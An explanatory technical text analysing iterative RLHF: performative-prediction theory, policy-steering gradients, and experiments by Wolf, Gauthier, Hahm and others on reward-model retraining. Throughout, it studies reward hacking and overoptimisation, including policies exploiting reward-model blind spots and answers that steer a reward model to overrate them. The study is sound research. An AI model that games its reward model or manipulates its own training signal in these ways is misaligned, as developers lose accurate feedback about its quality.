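*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies such feedback loops in general. In its example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The prediction changes the data the bank later uses to test and retrain its model. In iterative RLHF, the reward model changes the policy, which writes the next round's answers.

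Let $D(\phi)$ be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\phi$, and let $\ell$ be the loss on one data point $Z$. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it causes:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\phi_{\mathrm{PS}})}\left[\ell(Z; \phi)\right]$$

Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so the loop has come to rest. A performatively optimal model instead minimises the loss while taking its own effect on the data into account:

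$$\phi_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\phi)}\left[\ell(Z; \phi)\right]$$

A coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference between stable and optimal predictions. A feature $X$ is 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \phi X$, and the prediction pushes the coin in the predicted direction. Suppose the true probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + 0.2X + 0.2\phi X$. Repeated retraining moves $\phi$ from 0 to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching the stable value of 0.25, where the predictions match the true probabilities exactly. At the optimal value of 0.33, the model exaggerates the coin's bias but also makes the coin more predictable, so its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188).

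A low reward-model loss is therefore the wrong goal for RLHF. The loss could be low because the reward model keeps the policy at answers that are easy to tell apart. In the worked example, ranking accuracy is highest at the start, when the policy is worst.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is smooth. Its gradient changes by at most $L$ times any change in the parameters or the data.
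- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards by at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction, so it has one clear minimum.
- The data respond gently. Changing the parameters by some amount moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ times that amount, with $\varepsilon < \mu/L$.

Each retraining then multiplies the model's distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon L/\mu$. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If the loss also changes at a limited rate as the data change, the stable and optimal models are close together.

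If any one condition fails, the retraining loop may never converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Other systems that fail a condition may still converge, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

The theorem also assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use. In iterative RLHF this is true if every round restarts from the starting policy, but not if training continues from the latest one. If the worked example restarts each round, with $c = 1$ and the KL penalty measured from the starting policy, the mean answer goes through 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 and settles at two thirds, where average utility minus the KL penalty is highest. With restarts, the loop converges only if $c$ is below 2, half the earlier limit, because each round's policy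 depends entirely on the newest reward model.

### Whether RLHF meets the conditions

Wolf and colleagues apply this framework to iterated RLHF and argue that iterated RLHF generally violates the third condition. A small change in the reward model can significantly change the best policy, and with it the answers, so the theorem no longer guarantees convergence.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) explains such jumps mathematically. If two answers have scores of 1.00 and 0.99, a policy that only maximises the score always writes the first. Lowering the first answer's score by 0.02 makes the policy switch completely to the second. Near-ties like this are common when a prompt has many good answers. Xu also proves that adding a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, removes the jumps. Small changes in the reward then cause proportionally small changes in the policy, though the policy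 obtains somewhat less reward.

A KL penalty has a similar effect, which qualifies the argument of Wolf and colleagues. If retraining changes no answer's score by more than $\Delta$, the formula $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ implies that no answer's probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\Delta/\beta}$. For $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the change is at most 22%. With the coefficient of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used in training, the factor is $e^{200}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. With a penalty this weak, the policy's response is continuous in theory but far too strong for the condition $\varepsilon < \mu/L$. Real training stops long before it reaches the exact solution, which also limits how far the policy moves.

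The strong-convexity condition also fails. The comparison loss depends only on score differences, so it is completely flat in the direction that raises all scores equally. A penalty on large parameters can restore strong convexity in a linear reward model, but $\mu$ may then be very small, and the smaller it is, the less the answers can be allowed to change in response to the reward model. A neural network's loss is not even convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore defines the data distribution as a function of the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This describes a reward model more naturally, since a change in its parameters affects the policy only if it changes the scores.

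The finite-data version of the theorem also requires a number of samples per round that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which makes it impractically large for text. The conditions are most useful for identifying what makes a loop unstable, namely a reward model that the data barely constrain and a policy that reacts strongly to small changes in the reward model's scores.

### The policy's influence on the next reward model

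In the loops described so far, the policy maximises the current reward model's score as if that model would never change. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out how policy training would change if it accounted for the reward model's next retraining.

They treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by writing answers, and the reward model follows by refitting its parameters to them. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ for the reward model's loss, the response is

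$$\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi)$$

The policy's full objective is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, where $J$ is the average score minus the KL penalty. The policy's parameters affect this objective both through the answers and through the reward model that scores them. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

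PPO and similar algorithms use only $\partial J/\partial\theta$, the partial derivative with the reward model held fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest of the gradient the parameter-steering term.

Calculating this term requires $d\phi^*/d\theta$, the rate at which the refitted reward model changes with the policy. At the minimum of the reward model's loss, the gradient is zero, so $\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) = 0$. This holds for every $\theta$, and differentiating it gives

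$$H\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L} = 0, \qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $H = \nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\mathcal{L}$ is the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}$ measures how a change in the policy changes the slope of the loss, and $H^{-1}$ converts that change in slope into a movement of the minimum. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small change in slope moves the minimum a long way.

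The policy affects the reward model's loss only by changing how often each answer appears in the data. This makes it possible to write the steering term as a sum of contributions from individual answers. The full gradient then has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, but with a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \bar g^{\top} I(x,y), \qquad I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y), \qquad \bar g = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\right]$$

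The influence function $I(x,y)$ is a vector that describes how the reward model's parameters would move if one answer had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in which changing those parameters most increases the policy's average score. An answer therefore gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise that average score, and a penalty if it would lower it. The same derivation works for comparisons between an answer from the current policy and one from a fixed reference policy.

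### Testing the claim of alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out the steering term causes "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors. They propose foresighted policy optimisation, a training method that restores the term.

In their explanation, retraining lags behind the policy more than it reinforces errors. It may correct an overestimate, but by then the policy has moved to another region where the reward model is inaccurate. Their simulations label answers with the true utility or with a fixed model that stands in for it, so new labels do not confirm a mistake the way labels from annotators with a shared blind spot would.

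Gauthier and colleagues prove that ordinary training leads to a poor result in one simplified case, where the reward model is a linear function through the origin and the policy writes a single answer per round. Each update of the reward model then only lengthens or shortens its vector of weights, so the policy can never turn towards the ideal answer. The policy also overshoots the best point in the one direction it can move. Without weight decay (a small shrinking of the parameters at each update), the final reward model predicts the utility of the policy's answer exactly, but its slope is wrong because a single answer contains no information about slope. A policy that wrote varied answers would give the reward model much more to learn from. Gauthier and colleagues do not prove that a foresighted policy would do better in this case.

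The general derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. In a simulation with a small neural reward model, the loss's Hessian, $H$, was calculated at 81 points during training. Its smallest eigenvalue was negative every time and reached −10.2. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the reward model was not at a minimum, and the formula for how the minimum moves did not strictly apply. The steering correction calculated with $H^{-1}$ pointed in nearly the same direction as a simpler version without it, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports the simpler calculation as an approximation to the formula, but it does not show that the formula predicts how retraining would change the reward model.

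The reward model's capacity made a large difference in the same simulation. True utility was a sharp peak in ten dimensions, and ordinary iterative training ran for 4,000 rounds with five random seeds. A reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units left the policy far from the peak, while one with two layers of 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Both runs omitted the steering term, so its absence alone does not cause collapse. This is consistent with the mathematics, because if the reward model fits the labels exactly, $\nabla_\phi \ell$ is zero for every answer, and so is the steering term, apart from effects of regularisation.

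Keeping old data also helped. Enlarging the store of recent answers from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent collapse, but with the full history, the small reward model brought the policy close to the peak. The small network could therefore represent enough of the true utility to guide the policy, and its failure was probably due in part to forgetting.

Whether to keep old comparisons depends on whether the reward model can fit old and new answers together. If the model is too simple to do so, the old data can do harm. In the worked example with $c = 1$, suppose the line has to fit the comparisons from all rounds so far, with both answers in each pair from the same round. The old comparisons then keep the slope too steep, and the policy climbs to about 3.04, where utility has dropped to 0.73, before it turns back.

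It is also unclear whether foresight would improve a policy. Gauthier and colleagues' introduction describes an optimal foresighted policy as "naturally self-correcting", because it discounts answers that the reward model currently overrates. In their analysis, however, the steering term gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overestimating their own reward. A policy that follows the full gradient still maximises the reward model's score, and it can also raise that score by changing the reward model.

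The self-correcting behaviour appears most clearly in a simplified version of the term. It counts only an answer's effect on its own score, replaces $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix and uses squared error against the true utility $U$:

$$-\left(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\right)\left\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\right\|^2$$

An overrated answer gets a penalty because retraining would lower its score, and an underrated one gets a bonus. The full term also includes retraining's effects on the scores of all the other answers, and these effects can have the opposite sign.

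The worked example shows both outcomes, depending on which answers go into the training pairs. Suppose that the linear reward model learns from differences in true utility between paired answers. Scores have no natural zero, so let the starting policy's mean answer, $y = 0$, have a score of zero. The policy's average score is then the slope times $m$. Without a KL penalty towards the starting policy, and with small enough steps, the loop settles as follows:

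| Answers in each pair | Slope after retraining | Ordinary training settles at | A foresighted policy settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | $1 - m/2$ | 2 (utility 1) | 1 (utility 0.75) |
| One current, one from the starting policy | $1 - m/4$ | 4 (utility 0) | 2 (utility 1) |

When every pair includes an old answer, the reward model learns how much better the current answers are than the old ones. This average improvement stays positive until $m = 4$, so ordinary training goes far past the peak of true utility even with retraining every round. A foresighted policy maximises $m(1 - m/4)$, which is exactly the true utility, so it stops at the peak.

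When both answers come from the current policy, ordinary training reaches the peak on its own. A foresighted policy gives worse answers in this case. It maximises $m(1 - m/2)$ and stops at $m = 1$, because moving closer to the peak would flatten the reward model and lower the policy's score.

Gauthier and colleagues derive their result for pairs in which one answer comes from a fixed reference policy, and their language-model experiment also compares the current policy's answers with those of a fixed model. In the standard loop, the current policy generates both answers. The collapse they describe is a real possibility when the reward model has little capacity, forgets old data or learns from comparisons with a fixed opponent, but their analysis does not show that iterative RLHF generally collapses.

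### Guarantees for the whole loop

Other researchers have proved positive results for iterative RLHF under stronger assumptions. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that standard one-round methods need comparisons that cover all possible prompts and answers to guarantee finding the best policy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so no dataset can come close to covering them.

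They prove finite-sample guarantees, which limit how far the policy falls short of the best value of the KL-penalised objective after a given number of comparisons. When no new comparisons are available, the guarantee requires pessimism, which means keeping reward estimates deliberately low where the data are thin. When annotators can label new answers each round, it requires strategic exploration, in which a variant of the main policy generates answers that help to fill gaps in the data. Comparing only the main policy's most probable answers may leave those gaps open.

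These guarantees rest on two main assumptions about people and reward models. Annotators' choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward function $r^*$. That function must also be linear in known features of the prompt and answer,

$$r^*(x, y) = \langle w^*, f(x, y) \rangle$$

where $f$ lists the features and $w^*$ their unknown weights. Xiong and colleagues say that the analysis extends to more general reward functions, provided that they have a similarly simple underlying structure.

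They also limit the size of the weights to some number $B$, and their analysis uses the constant

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-B} + e^{B}}$$

which is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a score gap of $B$. It is about 0.20 for $B = 1$ and 0.007 for $B = 5$. When one answer is far better than the other, annotators almost always choose it, and their choices reveal little about the exact size of the gap.

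Xiong and colleagues assume linearity, which is their main disagreement with Ackermann and colleagues, who expect that the reward model cannot represent the true reward function. If the linearity assumption holds, one set of weights is correct for every policy, and the loop only has to collect enough varied data to find it. If the reward model is misspecified, the best weights keep changing with the policy, and Xiong and colleagues' guarantees do not apply. The guarantees also rely on treating whatever drives annotators' choices as the true reward, so if annotators consistently favour confident but false answers, the resulting policy will write them.

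Another approach uses no scores. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Ye and colleagues, who treat alignment as a game between two policies. Each policy is optimized to write answers that people prefer to the other's, with a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from the reference policy. The game allows preferences to run in a circle, as with answers A, B and C above, and requires only that the probabilities of preferring each answer in a pair add up to 1.

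If every policy allowed in the game gives positive probability to the same answers as the reference policy, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Both players use the same policy $\pi^*$ there. The equilibrium condition limits how often any other policy $\pi$ can beat it:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tau\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

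With $\tau = 0.01$, a policy that moves 10 nats further from the reference than $\pi^*$ does can win at most 60% of comparisons, and one that stays as close as $\pi^*$ can win at most half.

Training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. For some of the algorithms that Cai and colleagues survey, researchers have proved only that the average of the policies from all rounds converges. With circular preferences, the policy could produce mostly C in one round, B in the next and A in the one after. The average would be well balanced, but if a developer released only the latest policy, another policy could easily beat it. Other algorithms have a stronger guarantee that the last policy itself converges.

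## Four rounds with a simulated annotator

The theory leaves open what happens when a real language model goes through several rounds of PPO. Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment on this question. They repeated the loop four times with a gold reward model as the annotator, and varied which comparisons they kept, which reward models they trained against, and where they started the policy each round.

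### The set-up

The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. The policy was Pythia-410M, an open 410-million-parameter language model, which Wolf and colleagues first fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. The reward models started from smaller Pythia models with 70 or 160 million parameters. In place of human annotators, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, trained on human preferences.

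In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the comparisons for five epochs (passes through the data), starting from the same base model each time. They trained the policy against this reward model for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen prompts with both the reward model and the gold model. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 processor, and the gold scoring took another 18. They ran most configurations with eight different random seeds.

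The design adapts a one-round experiment by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which used the same gold model. That experiment in turn followed the method of Gao and colleagues. The main settings were:

| | Policy size | Reward model sizes | Training comparisons | KL penalty ($\beta$) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 3 million to 3 billion | 90,000 | 0 | 1 |
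| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 46,000 | several values | 1 |
| Wolf and colleagues | 410 million | 70 and 160 million | 1,000 per round | 0.0001 | 4 |

Wolf and colleagues therefore combined very few comparisons with a very weak KL penalty. When Coste and colleagues trained against a single reward model with noisy labels, they needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and this considerably reduced the policy's performance. Wolf and colleagues' penalty was 2,000 times weaker, which makes severe overoptimisation likely in the first round. This is useful for testing whether later rounds can correct it, but a careful developer would not train a product this way.

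### The gap narrows, then the gains flatten

The most successful configuration kept all comparisons, trained against the newest reward model and restarted from the initial policy each round. The gap between its proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and its later policies had higher gold scores at a given KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

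In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. When Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy each round, the fourth-round policies still had positive gold scores beyond that point with all three methods of choosing data.

A distance of 200 nats is large. The Anthropic run described earlier moved a little over 25 nats from its starting policy, and most of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs stayed below 150. KL divergence is summed over an answer's tokens, so figures from different experiments are only roughly comparable. Even so, the results between 50 and 200 nats probably matter more in practice than the collapse beyond 200.

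The flattening after three rounds has several possible causes. When a developer keeps all comparisons, the training set doubles in round two, grows by half in round three and by a third in round four. Gains from more data alone would shrink in much the same way. The formula from Gao and colleagues for $k$ rounds also has diminishing returns, since its $b\,d\log k$ term adds $0.69\,b\,d$ in the second round, $0.41\,b\,d$ in the third and $0.29\,b\,d$ in the fourth. However, it describes a policy that continues from round to round, not one that restarts. Small reward models may also have been unable to get much closer to the gold model. Four rounds with one small family of models cannot separate these explanations, so they do not establish three rounds as a general limit.

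### Comparing score distributions

Because average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores. They first rescaled both sets of scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policies it ranks higher. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions:

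$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are drawn independently from the proxy scores, and $b$ and $b'$ from the gold scores. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two scores are. It is 1 when they are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. If the two distributions are identical, a proxy score is on average as similar to a gold score as to another proxy score, so the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

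In the configuration that kept all comparisons, the MMD fell at first in each round, as the policy's answers became more like those in the reward model's training data. It then rose at high KL divergence, fastest in round one. Although the average scores had moved closer together over the rounds, the distributions still grew further apart when the policy moved far enough.

MMD's weakness is that it ignores which score belongs to which answer. The table compares three possible reward models on five invented answers with gold scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It treats the five scores as the whole distribution, rescales them as above and uses $\sigma = 1$.

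| Reward model | Scores for the five answers | MMD² | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0 | 0% |
| Shuffled | 0, 1, −2, 2, −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Stretched | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 0.04 | 100% |

The first two reward models have a perfect MMD because they use the same five numbers as the gold model. The third has the worst MMD, even though it orders every pair correctly. Rescaling the scores separately at each checkpoint also removes information, so a reward model that adds the same undeserved bonus to every answer of a new policy looks no worse than before.

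The experiment gives a reason not to treat MMD as a measure of success. Training the reward model on only the newest comparisons gave a consistently low MMD in the fourth round, but training it on all comparisons gave higher gold scores.

Wolf and colleagues report no ranking accuracy for any reward model, frozen or retrained. The retrained reward models must have ordered many answers correctly, because they guided the policy to higher gold scores. A reward model that nearly reversed the gold model's ranking would have made the policy worse from the first step. But the policy's improvement does not show that on-policy accuracy rose. In the worked example with a linear reward model, the retrained model's accuracy fell towards 50% while the policy approached the best answer. The four rounds produced all the reward models, policies and gold labels needed to fill in the accuracy table described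 earlier, so a replication could measure accuracy with little extra work.

### Which comparisons to keep

Of the three choices, the data made the largest difference. Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the training set, restarting the policy and using the newest reward model in each case:

- Keeping all comparisons gave the highest gold scores, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats.
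- Sampling equally from every round, with the total held at 1,000 comparisons, came second.
- Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons came a close third.

The order was already visible in the second round. All three methods did much better than a single round. A version of sampling in which each prompt appeared exactly once had a slight advantage between 100 and 250 nats, so repeated prompts explain little of the difference between sampling and keeping everything.

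Old comparisons plausibly help because every round restarts training from the same starting policy. As the policy trains, it again writes kinds of answers that earlier policies wrote, and the old comparisons train the reward model to rank them. A reward model trained only on the latest policy's answers may be least reliable at the beginning of the next training run.

The amount of data is a simpler explanation. By round four, the reward model that kept everything had 4,000 comparisons, four times as many as the others. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved beyond that point. Four times as much data helped substantially, but training for four epochs instead of one did not. If a similar threshold applied to Wolf and colleagues' models, the first reward model was below it, and the one that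 kept everything reached it in the second round.

The amount of data is not the whole explanation. The first-round reward model and the fourth-round model trained on only the newest data each had 1,000 comparisons, and both guided a policy from the same starting point, but only the first-round model led to the collapse. The two models differed in where their comparisons came from. This is good evidence that comparisons of a trained policy's answers make a reward model more robust, although this configuration had only four random seeds instead of eight.

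The experiment lacks a control with all 4,000 comparisons drawn from the starting policy. After four rounds, a developer has paid for 4,000 labels under all three methods, including those that discard most of them. Buying all the labels at the start would be simpler, and the results do not show how much worse that would be, if at all. Asghari and colleagues address this question more directly by comparing offline and periodic schedules at equal label counts.

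The choice of prompts also matters for such a control. Wolf and colleagues' algorithm uses the same prompts in every round, so keeping all the data gives up to four pairs of answers per prompt. A single round with 4,000 labels could repeat the prompts in the same way or use 4,000 different ones. Repeating them would isolate the effect of the newer policies' answers, while using different ones would be closer to what a developer would do.

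### Combining reward models

Keeping old reward models was less effective than keeping old comparisons, at least with the small models of 70 million parameters. At that size, averaging the scores of all the reward models so far did not significantly improve on using the newest one alone. Averaging their weights gave similar results, with some difference only at intermediate KL divergence. Every method was about equally good up to a KL divergence of roughly 50 nats.

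Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model, which seems to conflict with these results, but they used a different kind of ensemble. They trained five reward models on identical data and varied only the random seed, so no model had better data than the others, and their scores differed mainly where the data left the answer open. In the iterated loop, the members were trained on answers from different policies. The first-round model is in effect a frozen reward model scoring the fourth-round policy's answers, and a simple average gives its errors as much weight as the newest model's corrections.

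Taking the lowest score avoids this problem if at least one model does not overrate the answer. But scores have no natural zero. If one reward model's scores are all three points lower than another's, the minimum may always come from the first model, and the second has no effect. Wolf and colleagues' formula takes the minimum without first putting the scores on a common scale.

With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, both the average and the minimum improved substantially, and by the fourth round they nearly matched the results of keeping all comparisons. The larger models also improved the results of the other methods, but by less.

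A result from Gao and colleagues may help to explain this. They found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether the low loss comes from more parameters or from more data. If so, a larger model could partly make up for missing old comparisons. The results show that the ranking of methods at 70 million parameters is not a safe guide to their ranking at other sizes. But only two sizes were tested, both tiny by current standards, so it remains unclear which method would be best for a reward model with billions of parameters.

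### Where each round should start

The third choice had the clearest failure. Wolf and colleagues compared returning to the starting policy with continuing from the latest one, and with a blend of the two called linear interpolation towards initialisation. The blend sets the weights for the start of round $k$ to

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

where $\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}}$ is the policy at the start of the previous round, $\pi_{k-1}$ is the policy at its end, and $\eta$ sets how much of that round's training to keep. Setting $\eta = 1$ is the same as continuing.

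Restarting from the initial policy each round was the most reliable option. The continued policy overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. The restarted policy, with a reward model trained on the same kind of sampled data, improved every round. The blended policy also improved steadily on average, but its most severely overoptimised runs did not recover, and it did not catch up with the restarted policy.

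Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policy's failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that its answers had become less varied. This would hamper both parts of the loop, because reinforcement learning can only make an answer more common if the policy sometimes writes it, and the reward model learns little from comparing two nearly identical answers.

The KL-penalised objective suggests a second reason. Suppose that every round trains the policy to the exact optimum, with the penalty measured from where that round began. After $k$ rounds of continued training, the policy is

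$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y) + \dots + r_k(x,y))/\beta}$$

whereas a policy that restarts each round depends only on the newest reward model, $r_k$.

If the first reward model overrates some kind of answer by one point and every later model scores it correctly, restarting removes the error in the second round. Continuing leaves those answers $e^{1/\beta}$ times too probable, relative to correctly scored ones, in every later round. A later reward model would have to underrate them by a point to cancel the error. The correct part of the reward also accumulates, so the old error becomes a smaller part of the total. Real PPO training stops far short of the exact optimum, so this describes a tendency, not the size of the effect.

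Continuing is not always a mistake. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of loosening the KL penalty during training. One repeatedly moved the reference to the latest policy, and the other kept the original reference but divided $\beta$ by 2, 3 and so on. With a fixed reward model, both have the same ideal policy, as the formula for continued training shows when all the $r_i$ are equal. In practice, moving the reference gave higher gold rewards. The suggested explanation is that moving the reference keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

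Wolf and colleagues ran all 6,000 steps in every round and did not go back to the checkpoint with the best gold score, so the continued policy started its second round from a region where the reward model had already failed. They therefore recommend early stopping for any method that does not restart. A developer who stopped the first round at 100 nats and continued from there might get quite different results, which the experiment does not test.

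Restarting also discards useful training, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending might match or exceed restarting with more rounds. Blending benefited considerably from the larger reward model, perhaps because larger reward models lead to less severe overoptimisation and so leave a less degraded policy to blend.

### Small models and a perfect annotator

The policy's small size may be the lesser problem. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues cite this result to justify their choice of policy, but it comes from one round and two policies larger than theirs, so it is only partly reassuring.

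The size of the reward models matters more, since the experiment's results changed with it. The gold model had about 100 times as many parameters as the smaller reward models and 44 times as many as the larger ones. This difference in size represents human preferences being too complex for a reward model to capture fully, but nobody knows what ratio would match a modern reward model and a human annotator. Retraining may close more of the gap than it did here if the real mismatch is smaller, or less if annotators respond to things that no reward model can represent, such as facts they have looked up.

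The annotator was also perfectly consistent, because the gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, even when the scores were almost equal. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 60–75% between human annotators, so they repeated their experiment with 25% of the labels flipped. In best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles of reward models improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the models' scores prevented overoptimisation with clean labels but not with noisy ones.

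Human labels should get noisier in later rounds, as the two responses in each pair get closer in quality. The gold model's 1,000 labels in round four are as reliable as those in round one, so the simulation omits one of the main reasons to expect diminishing returns with human annotators.

A gold model also stays the same, whereas a company's annotators, instructions and standards change over the months that several rounds may take. Because the same gold model labels the data and judges the result, any bias in that model counts as true quality. The higher gold scores show that retraining brought the policy closer to what the annotator rewards, but not whether the loop would correct an annotator's mistakes.

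### Larger and later experiments

Two experiments from 2026 test related loops, though neither repeats the comparison of all three choices. Gauthier and colleagues ran 500 short rounds with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. A fixed copy of the Llama model supplied the preference labels. Only the last layer of the reward model was trained, which left little capacity to correct its errors.

The researchers compared ordinary training with foresighted training on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A separate language model judged the answers. The version of foresighted training that a developer could use in practice won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that also consulted the annotator while selecting answers for the policy to learn from won 440 and lost 256. Ordinary training therefore left room for improvement, but the larger margin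 required extra information from the annotator. The comparison covers only the final policies, so it does not show whether the reward model became more or less reliable over the 500 rounds.

The other experiment, from Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee's *Alignment Tampering* (2026), is closer in design. It ran for five rounds with a 7-billion-parameter policy, about 17 times the size of Wolf and colleagues'. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a training pair. The first round used 5,120 prompts, and each later round added 2,560 new ones. As in the most successful configuration above, the researchers kept all comparisons and restarted the policy each round. Unlike Wolf and colleagues, they collected new answers from the best checkpoint of the previous round.

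The starting policy had been deliberately trained so that its better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. The annotator chose those answers for their quality, but the reward model learned to favour the keyword too. In the first round, the share of answers containing the keyword rose to nearly 100%. Rounds two and three were much the same, and the rise was slower in round four. Retraining did not clearly suppress the keyword until round five, and by then answer quality was also improving more slowly.

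The training data explain the delay. After round one, the best policy used the keyword in almost every answer, and the published proportions imply that both answers contained it in about 97% of the pairs added in round two. Such pairs give no evidence for or against the keyword. Pairs with the keyword only in the worse answer would have corrected the error directly, but they never made up more than 0.12% of the data.

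The reward model's preference for the keyword therefore weakened mainly through dilution. As uninformative pairs accumulated, the share of pairs in which only the better answer contained the keyword fell from 41% in the first round to 17% in the fifth. Because all comparisons were kept, the misleading pairs from round one stayed in the training set throughout, a drawback that a gold score averaged over many prompts would not reveal. Training on only the newest comparisons might have removed the keyword sooner, but Hahm and colleagues did not try it.

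## Experiments that change how the two models are updated

Wolf and colleagues varied what they carried over from earlier rounds, but they always updated the two models in the same way. Other researchers have changed how often they update the models, how much weight they give old comparisons, what the policy is trained to maximise, and how they correct a faulty reward. Nearly all judged the result by the quality of the final policy, and few measured the reward model's ranking accuracy. A better policy in these experiments is therefore only indirect evidence of a more reliable reward model.

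### Offline, periodic and online training

The four-round experiment left open whether comparisons collected over several rounds are more useful than the same number collected at the start. Asghari and colleagues tested this with policies and reward models that started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They replaced human annotators with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This simulator scored the two responses in each pair, converted the scores into a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew the label at random with that probability. Pairs with similar scores therefore got noisy labels, unlike in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

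Training used 200,000 prompts, with one comparison for each. A policy's win rate was the average probability the simulator assigned to the policy's answer being preferred over the starting policy's answer, measured on 1,000 other prompts.

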